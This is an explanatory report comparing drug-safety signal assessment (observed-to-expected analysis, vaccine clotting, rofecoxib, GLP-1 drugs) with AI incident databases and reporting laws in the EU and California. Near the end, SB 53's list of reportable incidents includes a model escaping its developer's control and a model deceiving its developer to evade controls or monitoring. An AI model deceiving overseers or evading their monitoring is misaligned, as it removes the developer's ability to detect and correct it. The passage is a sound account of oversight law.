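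Even Khouri defends the method itself. He estimates that perhaps 60% to 70% of label changes after a drug's launch come from reporting databases, and gives the example of pioglitazone, a diabetes drug. A disproportionality analysis suggested a link with bladder cancer, later studies supported it, and the label changed. His estimate covers everything regulators learn from the reports, including by reading individual cases, so it does not show how much the ratios alone contribute.

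Since May 2025 the publisher Frontiers has required independent external validation for all studies of health datasets, rather than imposing a ban. Its pharmacology journal has rejected 739 submissions that used the FDA's database since July 2024, and has published nine since updating its guidelines in 2025. The validation rule addresses the main weakness better than a checklist or a fourth formula would, because it requires evidence from outside the reports.

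## How do regulators combine case reports with trials and population studies?

Regulators follow a set procedure for adding evidence from outside the case reports. The European Union calls its version signal management, and EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) sets out the steps. EMA's drug-safety committee, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), makes the main decisions.

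### From a suspicion to a decision

| Step | Evidence | Possible decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Individual reports, statistical flags, studies, medical literature | Look more closely at a drug-event pair, or leave it |
| Validation | Number and quality of cases, exposure, previous knowledge, clinical importance | Validate the signal, or decide that the evidence is insufficient for now |
| Confirmation | The validated signal and any earlier reviews | Send it to PRAC, or give reasons for not doing so |
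| Prioritisation | Severity, exposure, likely effect on patients | Set a timetable, move the question to another procedure, or stop |
| Assessment | All available evidence, including trials, population studies and laboratory work | Accept a new or changed risk, refute the signal, or ask for more data |
| Recommendation | The assessment report | Change the product information, require a study, start a wider review, or continue routine monitoring |

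EMA and the national authorities search for signals in EudraVigilance, the EU's database of reports, and should check it at least every six months. They don't have to pursue every drug-event pair that is statistically flagged, and they may pursue pairs that aren't. EMA also keeps a list of designated medical events, serious conditions that medicines often cause, and staff give reports of these events special attention regardless of the statistics. The list leaves out conditions common in the general population, according to EMA's *Signal management*.

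Evidence from single cases matters most at validation. The assessor removes duplicates, then counts the remaining cases and how many of them support a causal link, for example because the timing fits, the reaction returned on rechallenge or no other cause is likely. The assessor also compares the cases. If eight patients all fell ill about ten days after their first dose, the shared timing is evidence not found in any single report. A relation to dose, a plausible mechanism, the number of cases relative to exposure and disproportionate reporting can add support. EMA assigns no points to these considerations and sets no minimum number of cases, so the result depends on judgement.

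A PRAC member or national authority responsible for the drug then has 30 days to confirm the signal or explain why not. They may decline to confirm it because another procedure is already dealing with the question, or because the product information of similar medicines already covers it. Confirmation means only that PRAC should examine the signal, not that the drug caused the harm.

Regulators prioritize signals by what would be at stake if the drug were responsible. The criteria include the severity of the reaction, the number of people taking the drug and what would happen to patients who stopped. They do not include the strength of the causal evidence, so a weakly supported signal of liver failure can be assessed before a well-supported signal of a mild rash. Companies must notify the authorities within three working days of learning of a problem that may need urgent action, and the authorities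 can restrict a drug before the assessment ends.

In a standard assessment, companies have two months to submit data and PRAC has two more to assess it. Some signals need several rounds of this. Trials, health records, laboratory findings and data on how often the illness occurs without the drug usually enter the assessment at this stage.

EMA calls a signal "refuted" if the assessment cannot establish a causal link at the time. The word is misleading, because failing to establish a link is weaker than showing that none exists. A refuted signal can return later if better evidence emerges.

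### How many signals lead to action

Few suspicions get as far as PRAC. EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) gives the outcome of each potential signal that the agency's own staff reviewed during the year:

| Outcome | Potential signals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without validation | 894 | 74.4% |
| Kept under observation | 99 | 8.2% |
| Review still under way | 175 | 14.6% |
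| Sent to PRAC and assessed | 33 | 2.7% |
| Total | 1,201 | 100% |

Screening of EudraVigilance supplied 68% of the potential signals, the medical literature 27%, and other regulators 4%. EMA reviews only active substances found in at least one medicine with EU-wide authorisation. National authorities review the rest and sent PRAC another 27 signals, bringing its total to 60.

PRAC recommended a change to the product information for 26 of those 60 signals. For one of the 26, concerning the antipsychotic clozapine and dangerously low white-cell counts, it also recommended a letter to health professionals. Routine monitoring was enough for 12 other signals, one led to a wider review of the product, and 21 were unresolved at the end of the year. Two-thirds of the 39 completed assessments led to a recommended change, partly because earlier screening keeps most weak signals from reaching the committee.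 These counts don't show how many of the 894 closed signals were real or how many of the 26 changes were mistaken.

About 85% of the 60 signals used data from EudraVigilance. Drug companies searched the database themselves in a pilot from 2018 to 2025, but contributed far less. They submitted 61 separate notifications, of which 13 were valid and only one went on to PRAC. In 2025, an EU regulation ended both the pilot and the duty to submit such notifications. EMA's *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2026) scheduled a revision of Module IX to match.

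### Observed-to-expected analysis

Once there is a signal, an assessor needs to know how many cases coincidence would have produced among the drug's users. For a vaccine, the formula is

expected cases = doses given × risk window in years × background rate per person per year.

The risk window is the period after a dose in which the vaccine could plausibly cause the event. The background rate is how often the event occurs in similar people who did not receive the vaccine. Dividing observed by expected cases gives the observed-to-expected ratio. For a medicine that people take every day, the analyst uses the total time patients spent on it instead of the number of doses multiplied by the risk window.

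Here is an invented example. Health services give ten million doses of a vaccine. The risk window is 21 days, and the illness strikes two in every 100,000 people a year. The expected number is

10,000,000 × (21/365) × (2/100,000) = 11.5.

If 30 cases are reported within the window, the ratio is 30/11.5, or 2.6. Treating the count as a Poisson variable gives a 95% interval of 1.8 to 3.7, which seems to exclude coincidence. But the interval covers only random variation in the 30 cases, and the other inputs may be wrong too:

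| Change to the example | Observed | Expected | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 11.5 | 2.6 | 1.8–3.7 |
| Background rate is really 4 per 100,000 | 30 | 23.0 | 1.3 | 0.9–1.9 |
| Background rate is really 1 per 100,000 | 30 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 3.5–7.4 |
| Only 58% of the doses reached patients | 30 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 3.0–6.4 |
| Ten cases fail to meet the medical definition | 20 | 11.5 | 1.7 | 1.1–2.7 |

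The 58% comes from *Global Safety Assessment of Adverse Events of Special Interest*, an analysis of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine that used this share to estimate how many of the distributed doses were given. It assumed a 21-day window for expected cases but counted reports regardless of time to onset. This mismatch raises the ratio of observed to expected cases, which makes the analysis less likely to miss a harm but more likely to raise a false alarm.

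*The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool* describes how hard it was to get the data for these analyses during the pandemic. Serradell, Fretta and colleagues (2025), who work for vaccine makers, say that most reports lacked at least one key fact, such as age or time to onset, and that companies could not check most diagnoses. One regulator asked a company to include related terms such as sepsis in its search for multisystem inflammatory syndrome, a rare condition that can follow coronavirus infection. The syndrome affects 0.5 to 2 children per 100,000 a year after infection, while sepsis affects 300 to 600 adults per 100,000. Ordinary sepsis cases would hide any excess of the syndrome, and comparing the combined reports with the syndrome's rate alone would produce a very large false excess.

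Analysts traditionally used the method to examine signals they already had. For COVID-19 vaccines, EMA also required companies to use it to look for new ones, at first in monthly reports. Serradell and colleagues say that this work identified no new safety concern, and they recommend returning to the traditional use. Their employers would benefit from a lighter workload, but an experiment with health records gives their doubts some support.

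*Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* tested how well harms can be detected by comparing rates after vaccination with earlier background rates. The test used outcomes that the vaccines do not cause, and artificial harms added to the data at 1.5 to 4 times the normal risk. In the large databases, the comparisons missed 0% to 20% of the artificial harms, but most raised false alarms for 20% to 100% of the unrelated outcomes. Adjusting for age and sex helped only partly. A further correction based on the unrelated outcomes reduced false alarms to the intended level but made the method miss more harms.

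According to *Rare cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome after COVID-19 vaccination*, Germany's national authority treats a ratio of observed to expected cases as a signal, and calls for further studies, if its whole 95% confidence interval lies above 1. The study also counted cases of this nerve disorder after influenza vaccination for comparison, because a general fault in the data or the background rate could raise the ratios for both COVID-19 and influenza vaccines.

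A low ratio is not equally reassuring, because of under-reporting. Suppose that coincidence would produce E cases, that the vaccine multiplies the risk by RR, and that someone reports a share r of the true cases. There will be RR × E true cases and r × RR × E reports, so

observed/expected = r × RR.

If only 6% of cases are reported, which matches the median under-reporting rate of 94%, the ratio exceeds 1 only if the product raises the risk at least 17-fold or so. A product that doubled the risk would have a ratio of 0.12 and look protective. A high ratio also needs checking, because publicity can sharply increase the share of cases reported and wrong diagnoses can add reports of cases that never occurred.

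### Blood clots after adenoviral COVID-19 vaccines

The EU authorised AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine in January 2021 after trials with about 24,000 participants, of whom about 12,000 received the vaccine. If none of those 12,000 had a particular reaction, its true rate could still be as high as 1 in 4,000, using the rule of three at 95% confidence. The clotting reaction reported in March occurred in about 1 in 100,000 people, so trials of this size were unlikely to detect it.

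Some recently vaccinated people had developed clots in unusual places, such as the veins that drain the brain, together with low levels of platelets, which is strange because platelets help blood to clot. Denmark paused vaccination on 11 March. A week later, EMA published an observed-to-expected comparison for people under 50 in the 14 days after vaccination. There were 12 reported clots in the brain's venous sinuses, against 1.35 expected, a ratio of about 9. Reports of clots of all kinds were below the expected number, so a search for "blood clots" alone would have missed the problem.

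Serradell and colleagues note that the new syndrome had no established background rate. EMA's expected number included sinus clots with or without low platelets, so the expected number of sinus clots with low platelets must have been lower.

On 7 April, EMA concluded that the product information should list the syndrome as a very rare side effect. PRAC had reviewed 62 cases of sinus clots and 24 of clots in abdominal veins, 18 of them fatal. About 25 million people in the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom had received the vaccine by then. That month, Greinacher and colleagues described 11 patients in Germany and Austria who had fallen ill 5 to 16 days after vaccination. The researchers linked the illness to antibodies against platelet factor 4, a protein that platelets release. The same kind of antibody causes a rare reaction to heparin, a blood thinner, but none of these patients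 had received heparin before falling ill.

Pottegård and colleagues then measured the excess in a population study of 281,264 vaccinated adults in Denmark and Norway. They found seven cases of clots in the veins of the brain, about 20 times the expected number, or 2.5 extra cases per 100,000 people vaccinated.

Similar cases followed Johnson & Johnson's adenoviral vaccine in the United States. On 13 April, health agencies there recommended pausing its use after six reports of sinus clots with low platelets among more than 6.8 million doses. Reports involving a second vaccine made it harder to attribute the clots to a faulty batch or some peculiarity of the European reports.

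### Heart attacks with rofecoxib

The FDA approved rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, in May 1999. Many of its users were older people with arthritis, a group in which heart attacks are common whether or not they take a painkiller.

The first strong warning came from VIGOR, a trial published in 2000. It was designed to compare stomach damage in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis who took either rofecoxib or naproxen, an older painkiller. Heart attacks occurred in 0.4% of the rofecoxib group and 0.1% of the naproxen group. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart, much as aspirin does. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them.

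A placebo-controlled trial called APPROVe settled whether rofecoxib raised the risk of heart attacks, strokes and other events caused by clots. Its investigators were testing whether the drug could prevent growths in the bowel. Of 1,287 patients on rofecoxib, 46 had one of these events, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo. The relative risk was 1.92, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.19 to 3.11. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, more than five years after its approval.

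Population data also linked rofecoxib to heart disease. In 2005 Graham and colleagues published a study that included 8,143 cases of serious coronary heart disease among members of Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health plan. The odds of serious coronary heart disease were 59% higher among patients taking rofecoxib than among those taking celecoxib, a similar drug.

Case reports could hardly have led to the same conclusion. Suppose a 68-year-old man had a heart attack three months after starting rofecoxib, before anyone had shown a link. His case would score 2 on the Naranjo scale, or "possible": two points for timing, plus one for objective evidence, minus one for other possible causes. Stopping the drug would not help establish the cause, because a heart attack is a single event. Thousands of similar reports would get the same grade, including those about patients whom rofecoxib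 had harmed.

Counting reports would not have helped much either. In APPROVe, clot-related events occurred at a rate of 0.78 per 100 patient-years on placebo and 1.50 on rofecoxib. If a million similar patients took the drug for a year, they would have 7,800 events by coincidence and 7,200 more because of the drug. If 6% of these were reported, the regulator would receive 900 reports, far below the 7,800 events expected without the drug. Per million people, the excess would be almost 300 times as large as the one Pottegård and colleagues measured for the vaccine, yet much harder to see in the reports.

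### Suicidal thoughts with GLP-1 drugs

GLP-1 drugs, such as semaglutide, treat diabetes and obesity. The weight-loss brands Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound carried a warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour from their first US approval, because of reports about older weight-loss medicines. Versions for diabetes had no such warning. In July 2023 the FDA began investigating after it received reports of suicidal thoughts and actions in patients on GLP-1 drugs.

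Suicidal thoughts are common even without the drugs. In a US government survey for 2022, about 5% of adults said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year. At that rate, about 50,000 of every million users would seriously consider suicide in a given year even if the drugs had no effect. People with obesity or diabetes may have a different risk from the average adult, so this estimate could be misleading.

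The FDA's first review of trial data, published in January 2024, found no link. Individual trials had recorded so few cases that the estimate was very uncertain, and the agency said at the time that it could not rule out a small risk, as Deccan Herald (2026) reported. It then carried out two larger studies, which the FDA (2026) describes in its decision of 13 January 2026:

| | Pooled trials | Health insurance records |
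|---|---|---|
| Design | Meta-analysis of 91 placebo-controlled trials | Cohort of new users with type 2 diabetes, 2015 to 2023 |
| On a GLP-1 drug | 60,338 | 1,161,983 |
| Comparison group | 47,572 on placebo | 1,081,155 on SGLT2 inhibitors, another class of diabetes drug |
| Outcome | Suicidal thoughts or behaviour | Intentional self-harm |
| Result | No increased risk | No increased risk |

The trials also showed no increase in anxiety, depression, irritability or psychosis. The FDA asked the manufacturers to remove the warning from all three weight-loss brands.

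The two designs have different weaknesses. Randomisation makes the groups in a trial comparable, but trials often exclude vulnerable patients. The insurance records cover far more people in ordinary care, and comparing two diabetes drugs reduces confounding by indication. But the FDA had to adjust for other differences between the groups, and insurance claims do not reliably record suicidal thoughts. The patients in the cohort also all had diabetes, whereas the warning applied to weight-loss products. There was also no increase in a subgroup with both diabetes and obesity, but that only partly resolves the mismatch.

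The announcement does not give the number of cases, the risk ratios or their confidence intervals, so we can't tell how large an increase in risk the studies could exclude. If two equal groups each had 60 cases, for example, the risk ratio would be 1, but its 95% interval would run from about 0.7 to 1.4, which still allows a 40% increase. The evidence is good reason to reject a large average effect, but it cannot show that a GLP-1 drug played no part in a particular patient's crisis.

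### Background rate and distinctiveness

| | Clots with low platelets | Heart attacks with rofecoxib | Suicidal thoughts with GLP-1 drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency without the product | Very rare | Common in many users | Common |
| Distinctive findings | Unusual clot sites, low platelets, antibodies | None | None |
| What case reports achieved | Supported the regulator's first causal conclusion | Could not separate drug-related cases from others | Prompted an investigation |
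| Decisive evidence | Case series, observed-to-expected analysis, antibody tests | Placebo-controlled trial | Pooled trials and a large cohort |
| Time to the main decision | About a month after the first pauses | More than five years after approval | Two and a half years after the investigation began |

These histories suggest that case reports can support a causal conclusion largely on their own if the event rarely occurs without the product and has features that point to the product. They also suggest that if the event is common and looks the same whatever caused it, reports can justify an investigation but cannot show whether the product was the cause. EMA's list of designated medical events follows similar logic, since it leaves out common conditions.

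The live chikungunya vaccine is a hard test for the rule. EMA reports that in 2025 PRAC evaluated a signal of adverse events that put elderly patients in hospital, and that analysis of EudraVigilance was central to the evaluation. Hospital admission is common in old age and has many causes. If 10,000 older people received the vaccine and one in five people their age enters hospital each year, about 77 would enter hospital within 14 days of the dose by coincidence. When EMA announced its review in May 2025, it had 17 reports of serious events in people aged 62 to 89, two of whom had died. An observed-to-expected analysis of all admissions would probably have shown no excess.

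EMA nevertheless barred the vaccine for people aged 65 and over while it investigated. In July it lifted the age limit but advised using the vaccine only for people at significant risk of infection. The FDA suspended the American licence in August. It attributed one death from encephalitis (inflammation of the brain) to the vaccine because a test had found the vaccine strain in the patient's spinal fluid.

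So the rule needs two changes. First, the relevant background rate is that of the specific illness, with its timing and test results, rather than that of a broad category such as "hospital admission". Second, regulators can act before they know the cause, because a temporary restriction needs less evidence than a conclusion that the vaccine caused the illness, particularly if few people need the vaccine urgently.

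In the odds method, a high background rate lowers the prior odds that a product caused an event, but a finding such as vaccine virus in the patient's spinal fluid can outweigh those low odds. Assessors can therefore sometimes trace even a common event to a product.

Even a rare and distinctive condition may have a cause other than the vaccine. Coronavirus infection, for example, causes multisystem inflammatory syndrome, so if a child develops it after vaccination during a wave of infections, the doctor has to find out whether the child was infected. The antibodies in the clotting cases were stronger evidence because the patients had not received heparin, the best-known alternative cause.

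### The evidence behind drug withdrawals

Regulators and companies have often withdrawn drugs on much less evidence than they had for rofecoxib. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) looked for the best evidence of harm available before each product's first withdrawal. All but one of these withdrawals took place between 1953 and 2013.

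| Best available evidence | Products | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic reviews | 6 | 1.3% |
| Randomised trials | 27 | 5.8% |
| Non-randomised cohort or follow-up studies | 43 | 9.3% |
| Case reports | 330 | 71.4% |
| Reasoning from mechanism | 56 | 12.1% |

The grading system's category for case reports also includes case-control studies, which compare people who have an illness with people who do not and can be much more informative than a few anecdotes. Even so, the best evidence for five in six products came from the bottom two categories.

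Reliance on case reports seems to have fallen. They were the best evidence for 85% of withdrawn products launched in the 1950s, 64% of those launched in the 1990s and 35% of those launched between 2000 and 2008. The last figure covers only 26 products, and because the withdrawal data end in 2013, it omits any drug from that period whose harm took longer to emerge.

Onakpoya and colleagues recorded what evidence existed, not whether later research confirmed the harm, so the 71% figure doesn't show how often case reports were right. They also studied only withdrawn products. To measure how well case reports identify dangerous drugs, researchers would also need to study drugs that attracted similar reports and stayed on the market.

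Regulators often disagreed. Only 43 of the 462 products were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in a single country. This may partly reflect differences in which drugs were on sale or in how well countries monitor safety. But if one country withdrew a drug and its neighbours kept it for good reason, the case reports did not settle whether it should be withdrawn.

Some withdrawals look mistaken in hindsight. Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, left the American market in 1983 amid lawsuits claiming that it caused birth defects. Research did not support that claim, and in 2013 the FDA approved a product with the same two active ingredients.

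A withdrawal can also be reasonable even if the drug later proves harmless. A modest chance that a drug causes fatal liver damage may justify withdrawing it if patients have an equally good alternative, but only a warning if they have none. Because the decision depends on benefits and alternatives as well as causation, a withdrawal is weak evidence that the drug caused the harm. Withdrawal also makes causation harder to establish afterwards, because hardly any new patients take the drug and researchers have to rely on old records.

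## What do AI incident reports record, and when must they be filed?

Drug companies must pass on the reports they receive, and regulators get them in a standard format. Accounts of AI incidents mostly reach the public through journalists. Several organisations collect these accounts, each with its own rule for what counts as an incident. Legal duties to report AI incidents are recent and cover only the most serious events.

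### The public collections

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive of news articles, court filings and other documents. Anyone can submit a document, and the AIID encourages submissions even from people who doubt that the event qualifies. Editors attach each document to an incident ID, which is their own short account of the event, so ten articles about one crash should count as one incident. According to Atherton (2026), who co-wrote the database's editorial guide, editors added 148 incident IDs between May and July 2026, reaching number 1618. Some of the events were recent, but others, including a cluster from Kosovo, came from working through older reporting, so a rise in new IDs can reflect which reporting editors reviewed.

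The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has a much larger collection. Its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards at the start of December 2026. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an almost entirely automatic process:

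1. A news service called Event Registry groups articles about the same event and picks out events involving AI, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. If they class two of its three articles as hazards, an event that began as an incident becomes a hazard.
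4. Another model writes the title, summary and other details from three of the articles.
5. A model compares the new entry with the ten most similar existing ones and merges any that match.

The vote in the third step checks only the models' consistency, and the OECD does not independently verify the articles. Three newspapers that repeat the same police statement will agree even if the statement is wrong.

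The OECD's process adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. If a family sues a company a year after a death, the lawsuit will probably get its own OECD entry, whereas AIID's editors should attach it to the existing incident. Duplicates can also appear on the same day. Two OECD entries dated 1 December 2026 seem to describe the same attack on Canadian government networks, and one combines it with a simulated attack in a British test.

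The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs the AI Incident Tracker, which uses language models to label AIID's records by type of risk, severity and other features. The tracker does not collect incidents of its own. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* reports 1,600 classified incidents.

| Collection | Source of reports | Entries | Who labels them | Fields closest to cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
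| AI Incident Database | Public submissions and editors' research | Numbered up to 1618 (July 2026) | Human editors | Alleged developer and deployer; implicated systems |
| OECD monitor | News articles | About 19,533, including hazards (December 2026) | Language models | Written reason for the label "incident" or "hazard" |
| MIT tracker | AI Incident Database | 1,600 | Language models | Responsible entity, intent and timing |

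A fourth collection, the AIAAIC Repository, covers controversies about algorithms and automation as well as AI, and also accepts public submissions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the repository defines an incident as a sudden disruption, loss or crisis that comes to public attention and causes or could cause harm.

None of the fields in the table grades how likely it is that an AI system caused the harm. MIT's causal labels cover the source of the risk (an AI system, a person or something else), whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The AI Incident Database defines the source as whichever entity is "presented as the main cause of the risk". If the articles about two deaths both blame a chatbot, both deaths can be labelled "AI", even if the evidence is strong for one and very weak for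 the other.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of these labels. Two reviewers classified ten incidents separately and then agreed on a final set of answers, which MIT compared with those of eight language models. The reviewers' initial agreement on the severity of the harm was only fair, with a weighted kappa of 0.31. On the causal labels, every model matched the agreed answers more often than the reviewers had matched each other. But the reviewers used only the documents in AIID, so the test could not show whether an AI system had caused any of the harm.

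An older view of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* also shows a "classification confidence" for each incident. This concerns whether the label fits, not what caused the incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that existing collections do not systematically record the information needed to identify causes.

### "Alleged" harm and harm that AI "leads to"

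AIID defines an AI incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is "implicated". The OECD's definition requires that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm may be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment.

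In drug-safety terms, AIID's definition resembles a suspected adverse reaction and the OECD's resembles an established one. Taken literally, the OECD's definition requires someone to know that AI contributed to the harm before calling the event an incident. But language models make that decision from unverified news articles, so an OECD incident may be no better established than an AIID one. For example, one OECD entry concerns parents who are suing Google over its Gemini tools in schools. The model classified the case as an incident, although its explanation refers to "realized harm (or at least alleged harm)".

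AIID's editors are stricter about causation than its definition suggests. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells them to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Lane and colleagues define causation similarly in their method for drug cases, but a drug assessor works from a patient's history, while an AIID editor usually works from published accounts. Atherton and McGregor state that an incident title is not a finding of legal liability or technical causation, and that the AI system need not be the only or main cause.

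Applied strictly, this test would exclude some cases that a drug database would keep. Suppose a man loses his savings on an investment after asking a chatbot about it, and he was just as likely to have made the same investment without its advice. An editor could not conclude that he would probably have kept his money without the chatbot. A drug assessor with the same evidence would call the case "possible" and keep it in the database, where later reports might make the pattern clearer.

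Definitions also differ on near misses. Atherton and McGregor count a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power as a near-harm event, and therefore an incident. They usually don't count a robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because its safeguard worked. The OECD would class a near miss as a hazard, a category that also includes predictions. Its entries for 1 December 2026 include a warning that advanced AI could cause a collapse in asset prices. AIID's guide normally excludes forecasts if nothing has happened yet.

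The OECD monitor also counts harm to farmland from building data centres as an AI incident. AIID's editors might well reject that case, because AIID requires the AI itself to help produce the harm. The OECD's total is about 12 times AIID's latest incident number, but the two count such different things that the ratio is little evidence of how many incidents either has missed.

### Published studies listed as incidents

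The four requirements for a valid drug report can serve as a simple check on AI incident entries, with a harmed person in place of the patient and an AI system in place of the drug.

Two entries in the OECD monitor fail this check because they describe research. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* concerns a study of Danish psychiatric patients. The OECD's *Stanford Study Finds AI Therapy Chatbots Give Dangerous and Stigmatizing Mental Health Advice* concerns researchers who examined how chatbots respond to people with mental health problems. Applying the four requirements to the entries gives the following results, as an illustration:

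| Requirement | Danish study | Stanford study |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable harmed person | No, only a group of 54,000 patients | No, only users in general |
| Identifiable reporter | Probably, through the linked articles | Probably, through the linked articles |
| Suspected AI system | Partly: "AI chatbots, such as ChatGPT" | Yes, including GPT-4o and Llama |
| Harm | Described as a pattern: worse delusions, mania and suicidal thoughts | None described, only responses that could lead to harm |

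Neither entry would count as a valid case report, though both studies may be useful evidence about what chatbots can do. Drug regulators would treat such studies as scientific literature and would not add them to the case count.

The OECD's explanations also move from general to individual causation without new evidence. The summary of the Danish study says that chatbots "can worsen" symptoms, but the explanation says that their use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides", which is a claim about particular people. The entry says that the study included 54,000 patients but not how many worsened, so a reader could easily mistake that figure for the number harmed.

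In the explanation for the Stanford study, bad responses "can cause or exacerbate harm", but the conclusion is that harm occurred. If the study showed only that harm was plausible, the entry should be classified as a hazard under the OECD's own definition. Atherton and McGregor's rule is clearer. If a study reports a pattern without identifying particular events, their editors file it as an "issue", a separate category for risks and recurring concerns.

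### How reporting forms deal with uncertain causes

Several forms and taxonomies cover causes in more detail than the public collections do. The Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy, hosted by the AI Incident Database (AIID), comes closest to recording uncertainty. It covers what an AI system was meant to do, the technology it used and the technical failure behind its behaviour. Sidhu and colleagues explain that annotators mark each answer "known" or "potential", depending on how firmly they can assign it, and the database lists fields such as "Known AI Technical Failure".

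The GMF labels show how confident an annotator is in a technical explanation for a failure. For example, if police arrest the wrong man after a face-recognition system suggests a match, an annotator might record "distributional bias" as a potential failure, meaning that the training data may not have represented people like him well enough. "Potential" marks doubt about why the system made the error. A causality grade would address whether the error led to the arrest, which is uncertain because an officer might already have decided to arrest the man on other evidence. Nobody has applied the GMF taxonomy to the whole database.

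The OECD's common reporting framework, published in 2025, has 29 criteria and is meant to be a shared standard across countries. Reporters indicate whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and can choose from categories such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error. They can also describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system.

How directly an AI system caused harm is a separate question from how certain its role is. Investigators may be sure that a warehouse robot directly caused a worker's injury. They may also have logs proving that an AI system's incorrect summary contributed to a doctor missing a tumour. But someone can claim, with almost no evidence, that a chatbot directly caused a person's breakdown. The framework's categories record how a system allegedly contributed, and a causality grade would add how likely that contribution is.

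The European Commission leaves most of the causal analysis until later. According to Sidhu and colleagues, companies use its reporting templates to describe what went wrong with the system and the likely cause, and should give the definitive root cause in the final report. This is sensible, because a company may know very little in the first days. But a "likely cause" written as free text has no fixed level of probability, so two companies could use the phrase for very different degrees of confidence.

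The Commission also asks for the start date, end date and date of detection, but does not formally define them. Sidhu and colleagues observe that the "end date" could be when the company fixed the system or when the harm stopped. If a company records only one of these, an assessor cannot tell whether the harm stopped after the fix. Similarly, a drug report that records when treatment ended but not whether the patient recovered leaves out the dechallenge result.

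Forms differ partly because they serve different purposes. A regulator that wants an early warning needs a short report quickly, while an investigator needs logs and system documents. Sidhu and colleagues list the purpose of incident reports as one of the field's open problems.

### Reporting duties in the European Union

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. High-risk systems include certain tools for recruitment, credit scoring and emergency medical triage. A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

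- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A provider must report immediately after establishing a causal link between its system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The normal limit is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. For a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal relationship, and within 10 days. For a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the limit is two days. Providers can send an incomplete first report to meet these deadlines.

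The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced draft instructions for companies in September 2025 and gave August 2026 as the start date for Article 73. The law firm Latham & Watkins noted that comments were due by 7 November 2025 and that the Commission would then publish a final version, so details of the draft may have changed. According to another law firm, A&O Shearman, the Commission also wants to align its monitoring with the OECD's monitor and reporting framework. The OECD's monitor counts published studies as incidents, and if national authorities did the same, they would also mix studies with individual cases.

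The start date has also become less clear. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, reports that an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it may have little practical effect until then.

A separate rule covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to report serious incidents. On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a template for these reports based on Commitment 9 of the general-purpose AI code of practice, according to Digital Policy Alert. Signing the code is voluntary, but the legal duty to report also applies to companies that don't sign.

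The code uses a causal standard close to that of Article 73. Signatories report if their model directly or indirectly led to a listed harm, or if they suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that it did. They have the same deadlines of two, ten or 15 days for most harms, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). They must update unresolved cases at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolution. The report should cover the chain of events, the outputs that contributed and any safeguards that failed.

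### Reporting duties in California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to companies that train the largest AI models. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of incident:

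1. Someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or injury.
2. Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

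The fourth kind requires no harm, so a company may have to report a warning sign. The law covers far fewer ordinary injuries than drug-safety rules do. A teenager's suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot would usually not qualify, even with strong evidence that the chatbot contributed, because it involved no stolen model weights, catastrophic risk, or loss of control.

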